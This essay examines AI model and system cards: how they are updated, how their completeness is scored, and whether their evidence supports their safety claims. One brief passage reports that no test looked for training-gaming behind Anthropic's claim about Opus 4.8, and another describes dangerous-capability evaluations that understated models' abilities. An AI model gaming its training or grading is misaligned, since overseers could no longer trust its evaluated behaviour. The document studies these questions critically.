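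Safeguards can change faster than models because changing them doesn't require retraining. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a new safeguard to stop people using it to develop competing frontier models. By 11 June, the company had changed the safeguard to pass such requests to one of its Opus models. Anthropic corrected the description throughout the card and listed the main edits in the changelog.

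It also deleted a footnote about how models with the original safeguard behaved, calling it "no longer relevant". But in the section on model welfare, it kept its concerns about the original version and labelled them as applying to that version. Keeping and labelling the old text seems better, because customers used the original version for up to two days, and investigators will need the old description if a customer later reports a problem from that time. The EU makes companies keep old versions, but mostly for regulators, so a public archive of old cards would still be useful.

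A developer can also update a card when it makes the model available in a new way. Near the start of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) notes that it updated the card on 24 April to cover the safeguards for API access. Editing the card was a good choice because the model was the same and the new information concerned one way of using it.

For larger changes, a separate document preserves the record better. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when only a small group of partners had access to the models, and the full card 13 days later. Because the preview card has its own page, people can still check what OpenAI told those first users.

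### Measuring the delay

A simple measure of how well a company keeps up is the number of days between a change to a model and the matching change to its documentation:

delay = date of the documentation change − date of the model change

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) documents a change that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 so that it would respond better to people in distress. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, 24 days later.

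OpenAI's addendum compares the new version of the model with the one from 15 August. On a test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 0.273 to 0.926. On a test of unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the scores do not represent ordinary conversations. Some other results got slightly worse. For example, the rate of false answers on a set of factual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

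During those 24 days, the published documentation made the model look less safe for people in distress than it was, which is the less harmful kind of error. The August version's poor scores are more troubling. OpenAI could not have reported them at launch because the two tests did not exist yet. But by the time it published them, it had already replaced the model, so users learned of the scores too late to act on them.

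Other cases show how much the delay varies:

| Change | Date of change | Date of documentation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: better responses to distress | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 24 days |
| Fable 5: new form of a safeguard | Between 9 and 11 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | At most 2 days |
| GPT-5.5 Instant: June update | 24 June 2026 | 6 August 2026 or earlier | At most 43 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna: new ChatGPT versions | 6 August 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 0 days |

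The date for the June update comes from Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026), a page on a site that tracks changes to apps. It lists improvements in following complex instructions, keeping track of long conversations and giving local shopping results. Safety results also changed, with the score in the simulated conversations about self-harm rising from 0.852 for the May update to 0.967 for the June one. These scores are in OpenAI's August document, published 43 days after the June update, though the company may have already published them elsewhere.

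The measure requires a public date for the model change, and companies may not announce small changes. If a company never documents a change, the delay keeps growing but is left out of an average of completed cases, which would make the company look better than it is. Publication dates can also be unclear. For example, OpenAI dated the web version of the GPT-5.5 Instant card 5 May and the PDF 4 May.

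A short delay is not evidence of quality either, since a company could publish one vague sentence on the day of an update and record a delay of zero. The measure works best for specific claims, such as a test score or the description of a safeguard, because readers can tell whether the new text matches the new model.

### Hubs, addenda and chains of references

OpenAI tried to deal with outdated results in May 2025 by launching a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. The hub covered false statements, harmful content and how easily people could get around a model's restrictions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI said that system cards describe results at launch, whereas it would update the hub periodically.

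According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the hub also included GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier without a safety report. But the hub contained only a subset of OpenAI's results. A page of scores also has little room for the reasons behind a release or the problems that testers found, so it can supplement a card but not replace it. If OpenAI overwrites old scores, readers lose the record of what it knew at launch.

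On OpenAI's newer Deployment Safety hub, each update is a separate document, so adding one does not erase another. However, information about one model can end up in several places.

To follow GPT-6 Luna's safety results from the start, for example, a reader has to open at least three documents. The first has another model's name in its title. It is the card for GPT-6 Astra, to which OpenAI added an appendix about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. The OpenAI hub also lists an October update on Sol and Luna, and an addendum for a further update to Luna on 29 October.

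References to earlier cards can form a chain. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the company's safety measures as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. Readers need the GPT-5.2 card for what is new and the two older cards for the safeguards, and they have to work out for themselves which safeguards changed.

Google relies on such references more heavily. To understand the safety of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reader has to open:

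- the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, for changes in the automated safety tests and a summary of severe risks
- the Gemini 3 Pro card, for the safety policies, known limitations and measures against harm
- a separate report on severe risks, for the detailed evidence behind the summary

Even then, the size of a change is hard to judge without the earlier model's score. A rise of 0.33 percentage points means a third more failures if the earlier model failed 1% of the time, but only about 3% more if it failed 10% of the time.

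OpenAI's August document on GPT-5.6 refers to the July card for the safeguards but prints a full set of new safety scores beside those of older models. This adds pages and repeats some text, but it seems worthwhile for safety results because readers get the current ones in one place.

If a developer rewrites the section on safeguards in one card, the content of every later card that refers to that section also changes, even though nobody has edited those cards. A reference should therefore include the date or version of the older card and a link to a saved copy.

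### Counting changes by machine

Outsiders can monitor cards by saving copies and comparing them automatically. This catches unannounced edits, but a raw count of differences can be very misleading.

Anthropic published the Claude Sonnet 5 card on 30 June 2026. *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), an entry by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, compares copies from 8 and 14 July and reports 251 sentences modified, one added and one removed. The card's new changelog listed only one update, dated 10 July, to the section on BrowseComp.

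ConductAtlas attributes most of the 250 differences to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and found no apparent change to the safety findings, so the count doesn't mean Anthropic failed to disclose 250 substantive changes. Adding the changelog may have caused many of the differences. The Anthropic card originally went straight from its cover to the executive summary, so inserting a page between them would move everything after it. This would change the page number on each line of the long table of contents, and software could count every line as a modified sentence.

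Readers cannot check the figure of 251. On the page that should show the differences, ConductAtlas (2026) says it captured both versions as PDFs, which "cannot be text-compared". It doesn't explain how it arrived at the count.

The tracker also records changes to the web page around the card. In September, ConductAtlas (2026) reported a revision of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card that had only replaced links to other publications on the same page. Five days later, ConductAtlas (2026) logged a similar update, with no sentences added or removed.

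By contrast, the change from "low" to "very low" in the Fable 5 summary added one word. It was more important than all the formatting changes in the Sonnet 5 card, yet it would add only one to a simple count. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had also standardised that card's spelling to American English, and each change from "behaviour" to "behavior" would add to the count.

Better software for comparing versions of a card would ignore spacing, page numbers and spelling variants. It could flag changes to numbers, risk levels, model names and words such as "not", which a person could then check against the changelog. Developers could help by publishing cards as web pages or plain text as well as PDFs.

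A card's changelog may not cover everything the company has corrected elsewhere. By 1 July, Anthropic had sent journalists a new BrowseComp result for Sonnet 5, according to an update to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026). The new figures put the model roughly level with Opus 4.8. The card's entry of 10 July concerns the same test but may record a different change. Anthropic's launch announcement has its own changelog, where Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 August that the introductory price had become permanent. One shared log for each model would save readers from piecing this together.

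### Editing cards on Hugging Face

Open-weight models have a better system for tracking edits to their cards. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file called README, stored in the same repository as the model's weights. The site uses Git, a version control system that records the date, author and exact lines changed in each saved edit, or commit. Users can also propose a correction, which the model's owner can accept or reject.

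Keeping a card in the same repository as the model weights makes silent edits much harder. Anyone can also calculate the delay between a change to the weights and the matching change to the card, because the commit history dates both changes. The record is not perfect, since owners can delete a repository or combine old commits into one. Many commit messages, such as "Update README.md", are also too vague to replace a changelog because they include no reason for the change.

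In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) studied hundreds of thousands of commits on Hugging Face and found that developers tend to group significant changes, including documentation changes, into formal releases. This suits readers who check a model only when a new version comes out, but a known error may stay in the card until the next release.

Copies of a model make corrections harder. People download open-weight models, train them further or compress them to run on smaller computers, and publish the results with their own cards. If the original developer corrects its card, the correction does not reach those cards. The developer also cannot replace the weights on other people's computers, so an old version may remain in use long after the developer has updated the documentation.

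In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that a modified copy's card tends to be shorter than the parent model's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also changed between parent and copy, often in breach of the original model's terms.

If someone publishes a copy of a model that they have only compressed, its card may need only a link to the original card and a few lines about the compression. Further training can weaken the safety behaviour that the original card describes, so anyone who has trained the copy further needs to repeat the relevant tests, or at least warn readers that the old results may no longer apply.

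Hugging Face lets the owner of a modified model name the original in a standard field at the top of the card. The site could use this field to alert owners when the original developer corrects a safety result. They would still have to decide whether the correction applies to their version, and many publish a model once and never return to it.

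## Judging whether a published card is complete and supports its claims

An up-to-date card can still have gaps, weak arguments or warnings that nobody notices. A reader can judge a card by checking first whether it includes the expected items, then whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and finally whether the people who need the information can find and use it. Large studies have concentrated on the first check because software can count sections far more easily than it can judge an argument.

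### Calculating a completeness score

Zhang and colleagues measured completeness against a reference card. A reader who has no reference card can use a list of expected items instead:

completeness = items present ÷ items expected

A reader who cares more about some items can give them extra weight:

weighted completeness = total weight of items present ÷ total weight of items expected

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that read handwritten forms. It lists ten items that it expects in a model card and gives three of them a weight of 3 because they are directly relevant to whether the model is safe to use.

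| Expected item | Weight | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Release date | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Contact address | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | 1 | Yes | No |
| Training hardware | 1 | Yes | No |
| How to cite the model | 1 | Yes | No |
| Intended uses | 3 | No | Yes |
| Test results | 3 | No | Yes |
| Known limits | 3 | No | Yes |

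Both cards contain seven of the ten items, so each has an unweighted score of 0.7. With the weights, Card A scores 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44, and Card B scores 13 ÷ 16, or 0.81. Card B is far more useful to the hospital. A researcher who wanted to rebuild the model could reasonably choose weights that put Card A ahead.

Weights don't measure the quality of an entry. A card that lists only "may make mistakes" under known limits earns the same three points as one that gives the error rate for handwritten dates. Scorers can award partial credit. Toma and colleagues did so because the items on their checklist varied so much in size, but they acknowledge that deciding what counts as a partial match is subjective.

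*AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper on generating cards automatically, gives a formula for scoring a card's completeness and reliability. A missing field scores 0, and a completed one scores 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on how reliable the information is. The card's score is the unweighted average of its field scores. A field that doesn't apply to the model also scores 1, so developers could raise a card's score by marking fields they would rather not fill in as "not applicable".

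A document can score perfectly for completeness and still be poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) rates the EU's mandatory training summaries on eight qualities. The summary for SmolLM, a small language model, scored 100% for completeness but only 58% for usefulness and 50% for correctness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation records, warns that developers may present high completeness scores as evidence that their evaluations are good.

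### Model cards on Hugging Face

The best-known survey of what cards contain is now mainly of historical interest. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8%. The paper also gives 44.2%, which doesn't match these counts. The documented models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

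Liang and colleagues then used keywords to find out which sections each card had:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had trained a model much more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Counting sections probably overstates how much they documented, because a section could count even if it contained little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, included results such as accuracy scores. Liang and colleagues used software to sort sentences by topic, so these figures are approximate.

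About 85% of the sections on environmental impact came from two tools that train a model and write part of its card automatically. Such tools are an easy way to make cards more complete, but they work only for facts the computer already has, such as energy use. Somebody still has to enter the uses the developer had in mind.

### An experiment with 42 new cards

Cards for the 100 most popular models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 words overall. Good cards may attract users, or developers may take more trouble over models that people already use. Liang and colleagues tried to find out by adding cards to 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words.

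One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the new cards. They averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, or 28 hours in all. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For each model, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models that got no new card, to allow for changes that affected the whole site:

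effect = change for models with new cards − change for the comparison models

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

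Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few unusual ones could also have strongly influenced the average.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cards increase downloads. It also provides little evidence about whether cards help people choose well, because a good card should sometimes reduce downloads when readers learn that the model is unsuitable.

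### The 500 most downloaded models in 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence, 376 (75.2%) had fields about safety, and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

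Of all the models on the site, including many that hardly anyone used, 43% had cards. Three years later, almost 100% of the most popular models had them. Because the two figures cover different groups of models, they don't show how much the overall share changed.

The share of models with a use policy depends on whether Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, are counted as having one. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out because the cards and licences don't refer to it. Including it would almost double the share, to about 40%. Leaving it out is sensible for judging cards, since someone who reads only the card and licence wouldn't learn that the policy exists.

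Chae and colleagues also counted words related to safety. The most common subjects were information security (288 cards), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256), and harmful bias (183). A keyword count includes any mention, however empty, and Chae and colleagues criticise many cards for relying on broad warnings without describing a test or an observed failure. They also found that developers rarely disclose whether they trained a model on text from another company's model, which may have passed on that model's habits.

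Chae and colleagues found that the number of downloads barely predicted how many of these words a card contained. The developer's identity predicted it much better, with Meta and Google using more of them than Alibaba. This is compatible with the earlier finding that popular models had longer cards, because Liang and colleagues compared the top models with everything else on the site, whereas Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another.

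### Scoring documentation with AI

Keyword counts are easy to run but crude. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models to read the documentation instead. Its checklist has eight sections and gives the most weight to safety evaluation (25%) and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks (20%). The paper's text mentions 23 subsections, but the published checklist has 36.

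For each subsection, a program searches the web for relevant passages in cards, reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decides. Scoring the documentation of 50 models this way cost less than $3.

Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most other developers' documentation scored below 60%. Because of missing or thin information, the 50 models together lost 74% of the available points for deceptive behaviour (148 of 200, at four points per model), 62% for false statements and 58% for child safety.

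Some of these gaps may be harmless. The sample includes vision models, and a model that only labels photographs hardly needs a test for deception. It would be fairer to let scorers remove items that don't apply, but someone would have to check that developers didn't abuse the option.

The search can also miss information that is in a card, and the program may then record it as absent. In a separate sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names. Developers put information about how to use a model under 97 different headings. This variation makes cards hard for software to score and for people to compare.

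### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure of how much AI companies disclose. Researchers mainly from Stanford, Princeton and MIT have produced it since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

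The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people used their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make a model look better than it is.

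The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced some indicators and made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

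Some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published figures for the computation, energy and carbon emissions from training its model, but in 2025 it did not. A specific change like this is better evidence of declining openness than the average.

The index measures companies, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model's card is bad. Its indicators include an organisation chart, water use and a policy on whistleblowers. Each indicator counts equally, so leaving out water use lowers a company's score as much as leaving out the results of risk evaluations, though most buyers would want to weight the two differently.

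### Why two measures can disagree

xAI scored about 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index. The two measures came out in the same month, so a reader could reach opposite conclusions by choosing one or the other.

The results differ partly because the Atlas gives almost half its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, while the Stanford index gives a third of its points to the resources used to build a model, the area where companies disclose least. The index also scored an older model, Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documentation for Grok 4.1.

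The Atlas figure may still be too high. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, September 2026), an article in the newsletter Free Systems, called Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. If that is right, the Atlas's language models probably gave xAI credit for short passages that a person would have marked down. Anyone using a completeness score should look at the checklist and a few of the individual marks before relying on the total.

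### Comparing conclusions with evidence

A reader can check whether a card supports its claims with three questions from Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*: what exactly does the company claim, what did it test, and do the two match? Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.8's guesses about how it would be graded had not made it behave worse in practice, but no test had looked specifically for training-gaming, so the claim doesn't match the testing.

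A company also has to report a test in enough detail for readers to interpret the score. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked this by comparing companies' reports on three models from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

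Between them, the companies fully met eight of the 23 criteria and partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven, which include printing a sample question and stating which results would have changed the conclusion. The best practice was spread across companies and tests, and Google fully or partly met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria for any single test.

Reed and colleagues show how missing details can change a reader's impression. On six tests, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model outscored them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison was not exact.

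In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, choosing one correct answer to each question. After the report came out, the test's creators recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI could not have known about the recommendation, but the easier version did not detect a real difference between the models.

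Their study covers only three reports and one kind of test, and the scoring involved judgement. They tried to limit this by discussing each rating as a group, sending a summary to each company's safety team, and considering any objections before settling the ratings.

### The case against company evaluation reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, made a harsher criticism in June 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies publish test scores and then declare a model safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion.

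OpenAI said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. o3 matched or beat human experts in three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and it did so well in the fourth that the test was losing its value. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it didn't give them or say what score would have changed it.

Stein-Perlman made a similar objection to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous. That comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because both models could have been above the danger threshold.

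Companies may also fail to bring out a model's full ability, for example by withholding tools or allowing only one attempt. Stein-Perlman gives several cases:

| Company | Test | Original score | Score with a different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, from METR |
| Meta | One set of cybersecurity tasks | 5% | 100%, from outside researchers |
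| Google DeepMind | AI research tasks | About 0.15 | About 0.72, after DeepMind allowed several attempts |

In the Anthropic case, Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24, only 0.03 more than Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic's and METR's results for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times that amount. A reader could therefore learn very little about the models' real limits from Anthropic's scores.

According to Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic attributed this difference in its card to "internal infrastructural differences" and said it aimed to reduce them. The explanation is a reason not to compare the scores directly, but readers still can't tell which one is closer to the model's real ability. Meta later listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method. DeepMind's recalculation was a better response because it gave readers a more realistic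 figure.

There is also some disagreement about how to score repeated attempts. Stein-Perlman thinks companies should usually count a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of several attempts, since a user can often try again, but reports that someone at Anthropic disagreed about this for a coding test. The best choice depends on the risk, because repeated attempts help a criminal who can easily check each result but not one who has a single chance. Companies could report the success rates for both single and repeated attempts.

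Stein-Perlman calls the examples of poor testing "cherry-picked", so they don't show how common the problem is. A company's conclusion can also be true even when its tests could not have established it, as when Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities. All the examples date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The central request, that companies say how they interpret each important result and what would change their minds, is still reasonable and would add only a few sentences to most cards.

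### Mapping the claims in the GPT-5 card

An argument in a long card may be spread over many pages, which makes gaps difficult to see. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to solve this in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (2026) by drawing the argument as a diagram. Two researchers listed the claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 card and worked out which requirement each claim was meant to satisfy. After reviewing the results with a third expert, they had 74 claims and 22 requirements.

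Each diagram has a conclusion at the top, the method of supporting it in the middle and the evidence at the bottom. For the requirement that GPT-5 be fair, the method was a test for bias and the only evidence was the result on one benchmark, BBQ. OpenAI had not defined what it meant by fairness, so a reader could not tell whether one benchmark was enough.

By contrast, 29 of the 74 claims concerned chemical and biological abilities. OpenAI had discussed the two subjects together, but the diagram for this requirement showed that its support for them differed. OpenAI relied on its safeguards for both, adding three further lines of argument for biological risks but only a single assessment against a threshold for chemical risks. Half of the evidence for the requirement was about safeguards, so the conclusion depended heavily on them working as OpenAI expected.

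Another requirement concerned users who become emotionally dependent on the model. Khuu and colleagues traced it to a statement about OpenAI's plans for future research and found no supporting evidence in the card. A reader who checked only for a section on emotional dependence would have counted the requirement as present.

The method is limited because a diagram shows that evidence exists but not that it is strong. The researchers also had to infer the requirements, because OpenAI had not stated them explicitly, and at least one looks wrong. It requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI tests for self-improvement because it considers this capability a danger.

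Their meetings alone took about ten hours, so few customers could do the same for every model they use. A developer could do it more easily while drafting the card, since its staff already know what each test was for. Publishing the diagram with the card would let outsiders spend their time judging the evidence instead of searching for it.

### How long the cards are

Length matters for the third check because people cannot use information they never reach. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards in September 2026, along with release pages and evaluation reports. They report that the cards total about 476,000 words and that the system cards average about 30,700.

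A total of 476,000 words across 22 documents is an average of about 21,600, so the 30,700-word average can't cover all of them. It applies only to the system cards, and there can be at most 15 of those. If there were 15, the other seven documents would average about 2,200 words, which is plausible for short model cards.

An average system card takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute, and is about 160 times as long as the average Hugging Face card in 2022.

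Page counts vary just as much, from six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 319 for the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, but they are only a rough guide. Khuu and colleagues give 60 pages for the GPT-4 card, about twice the length of the part before the references. For the GPT-5 card, they give 60 pages in one place and 64 in another. Page counts for Google's cards also understate how much there is to read, because readers have to open other documents for the missing details.

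A long card can still be a good one. A specialist in cyberattacks can go straight to the relevant section and may wish it were longer. Length is a bigger problem for a small business that wants to know whether it can use the model to answer customers' questions. The business needs a short summary that links to the evidence and agrees with the rest of the card.

Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful facts about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They found the models hard to compare because companies run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. A very short summary can make this worse by putting two scores side by side without the conditions that produced them. Leaving out a comparison would be safer than printing one that needs a paragraph of warnings.

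### Telling the right people

Sometimes a company discloses a fact in its card but the people affected still don't hear about it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that it would reroute some requests to another model, but it did not otherwise make this plain.

The card would get full marks for this item on a completeness checklist. But a customer who had not read it could blame Fable 5 for a poor answer from another model, and a researcher comparing models could attribute a score to the wrong one. Anthropic could have informed both by adding a sentence about rerouting to the launch announcement and showing a notice whenever it rerouted a request.

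A much narrower card from November 2026 gave readers information they could act on. It described a classifier released by OpenAI that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, including images that investigators have not seen before. Technology companies, charities and governments use such classifiers to block uploads and decide which reports to examine first. The makers of similar classifiers had published almost nothing about how well their classifiers worked.

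*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) praises the card for its details on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that show abuse, and recall is the share of abuse images that the classifier flags. An organisation can usually catch more abuse by flagging images at a lower level of certainty, but its staff then have to review more false alarms. With both figures, it can choose a suitable level and decide how many reviewers it needs.

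OpenAI also published results by age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. An organisation that knows about the difference can add human review or other checks, and OpenAI can look for the cause.

Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap in practice depends on whether the test images resemble those that organisations encounter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, was the lead author of the original model card proposal, so her support for publishing a card is unsurprising, but their reasons are specific enough for others to assess. They also note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because the makers of those classifiers don't publish cards. Until those makers do, OpenAI's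 published gap is not a reason for a buyer to prefer a classifier with no published results.

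## What leads a company to document well or badly

A company has reasons for and against being as open as OpenAI was about its classifier for child sexual abuse images. Good documentation can win customers, reduce legal risk, improve the company's reputation and help its own staff. But it can reveal secrets, delay a release or give critics something to quote.

### Studies of the people who write documentation

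Much of the evidence on these incentives comes from interviews that predate today's system cards. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied 14 people in four teams at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. The paper doesn't name the company, but four of its five authors worked at Microsoft. The researchers interviewed each person twice and asked them, between interviews, to answer 51 questions about a dataset they had recently used.

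The participants thought documentation was useful but wrote it mostly for themselves. They kept information in wikis, slides, emails and code, and often left technical terms unexplained. When the form asked whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used, five participants gave some version of "no".

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 people: 12 at AI platform companies, eight at big technology companies and four at consulting firms. Many of their organisations struggled to see a return on documentation and gave it low priority unless a regulation or business requirement forced them to do it. A startup founder called it a "luxury". Another startup's chief technology officer said the board would rather pay for another data scientist than a risk manager. Big companies had more money but so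 many models that they had to choose which ones to document, and the people who knew the older models had often left.

Chang and Custis chose participants who already worked on documentation, so companies with no interest in it are probably underrepresented. Documentation in 2022 may have been worse than their study suggests.

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 studies with evidence about the use of documentation. The proposals suggest that documentation can inform users about risks, help teams communicate, prompt staff to think about ethics and improve development in general. Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation improves how companies govern AI, but they did find that companies rarely prioritize it unless the law or a client requires it. Staff in a hurry leave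 questions blank or reuse text about a different system.

The three works agree closely, but they are not independent. The 22 studies include both sets of interviews, and Winecoff and Bogen cite those interviews for several of their main findings about incentives.

In a newer and much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) cover 161 studies of people working in the industry, published up to August 2025. They conclude that awareness of responsible AI has grown and that more companies use documentation and similar tools, but that staff still lack training and support from their organisations. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the review provides little evidence about the Chinese companies behind many leading open-weight models. Interviews with the people who write system cards at the leading companies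 still seem scarce.

### Customers' needs

Sellers have a reason to explain their models, because a customer who can't tell whether a model is suitable may buy another one. Companies that build a model into their own systems need more than a model card to judge their risks, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025).

Some clients of the firms in Chang and Custis's study asked for thorough documentation, while others told the firms not to prioritize it. One participant said most people seem to call technical support before they read anything.

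Customers' needs also affect what goes into a card. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked closely at 18 cards for popular models on Hugging Face. The cards' main features helped people understand the model, try it, find related code or research, and cite it. Twelve of the 18 also discussed intended uses, limits, risks or misuse. But these cards may be unusually good, since the typical one was more than twice as long as the typical card for a popular model.

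*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß 2025) compared guidelines on AI ethics with ten model cards and three earlier surveys of model cards. Developers wrote mostly about what their models could do and how reliable they were, and neglected fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. This is roughly what one would expect if developers wrote the cards mainly for buyers. An employer choosing a model to screen job applications has good reason to ask how accurate it is, but an applicant it wrongly rejects, who isn't the customer, has more reason to ask whether it is fair.

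### Legal exposure

The 2022 interviewees said that companies neglected documentation partly because no law required it. The EU and California now require some documentation, and New York soon will. How strongly these laws motivate companies depends on the penalties, which can be far larger in the EU than in California.

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face for reactions to the EU AI Act. They covered more than 4.2 million cards, one million discussions and 73 million commits up to September 2026, shortly after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Only about 1,500 of these records mentioned the Act. In the cards that did, developers mostly claimed to comply or assigned responsibility to someone else, such as the user, and said little about how they had complied.

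This is weak evidence of non-compliance. Many models on the site are too specialised to be covered by the rules on general-purpose models, the Act exempts most open-source developers from much of the paperwork, and a developer can comply without mentioning the law. A month is also a short time to change millions of cards.

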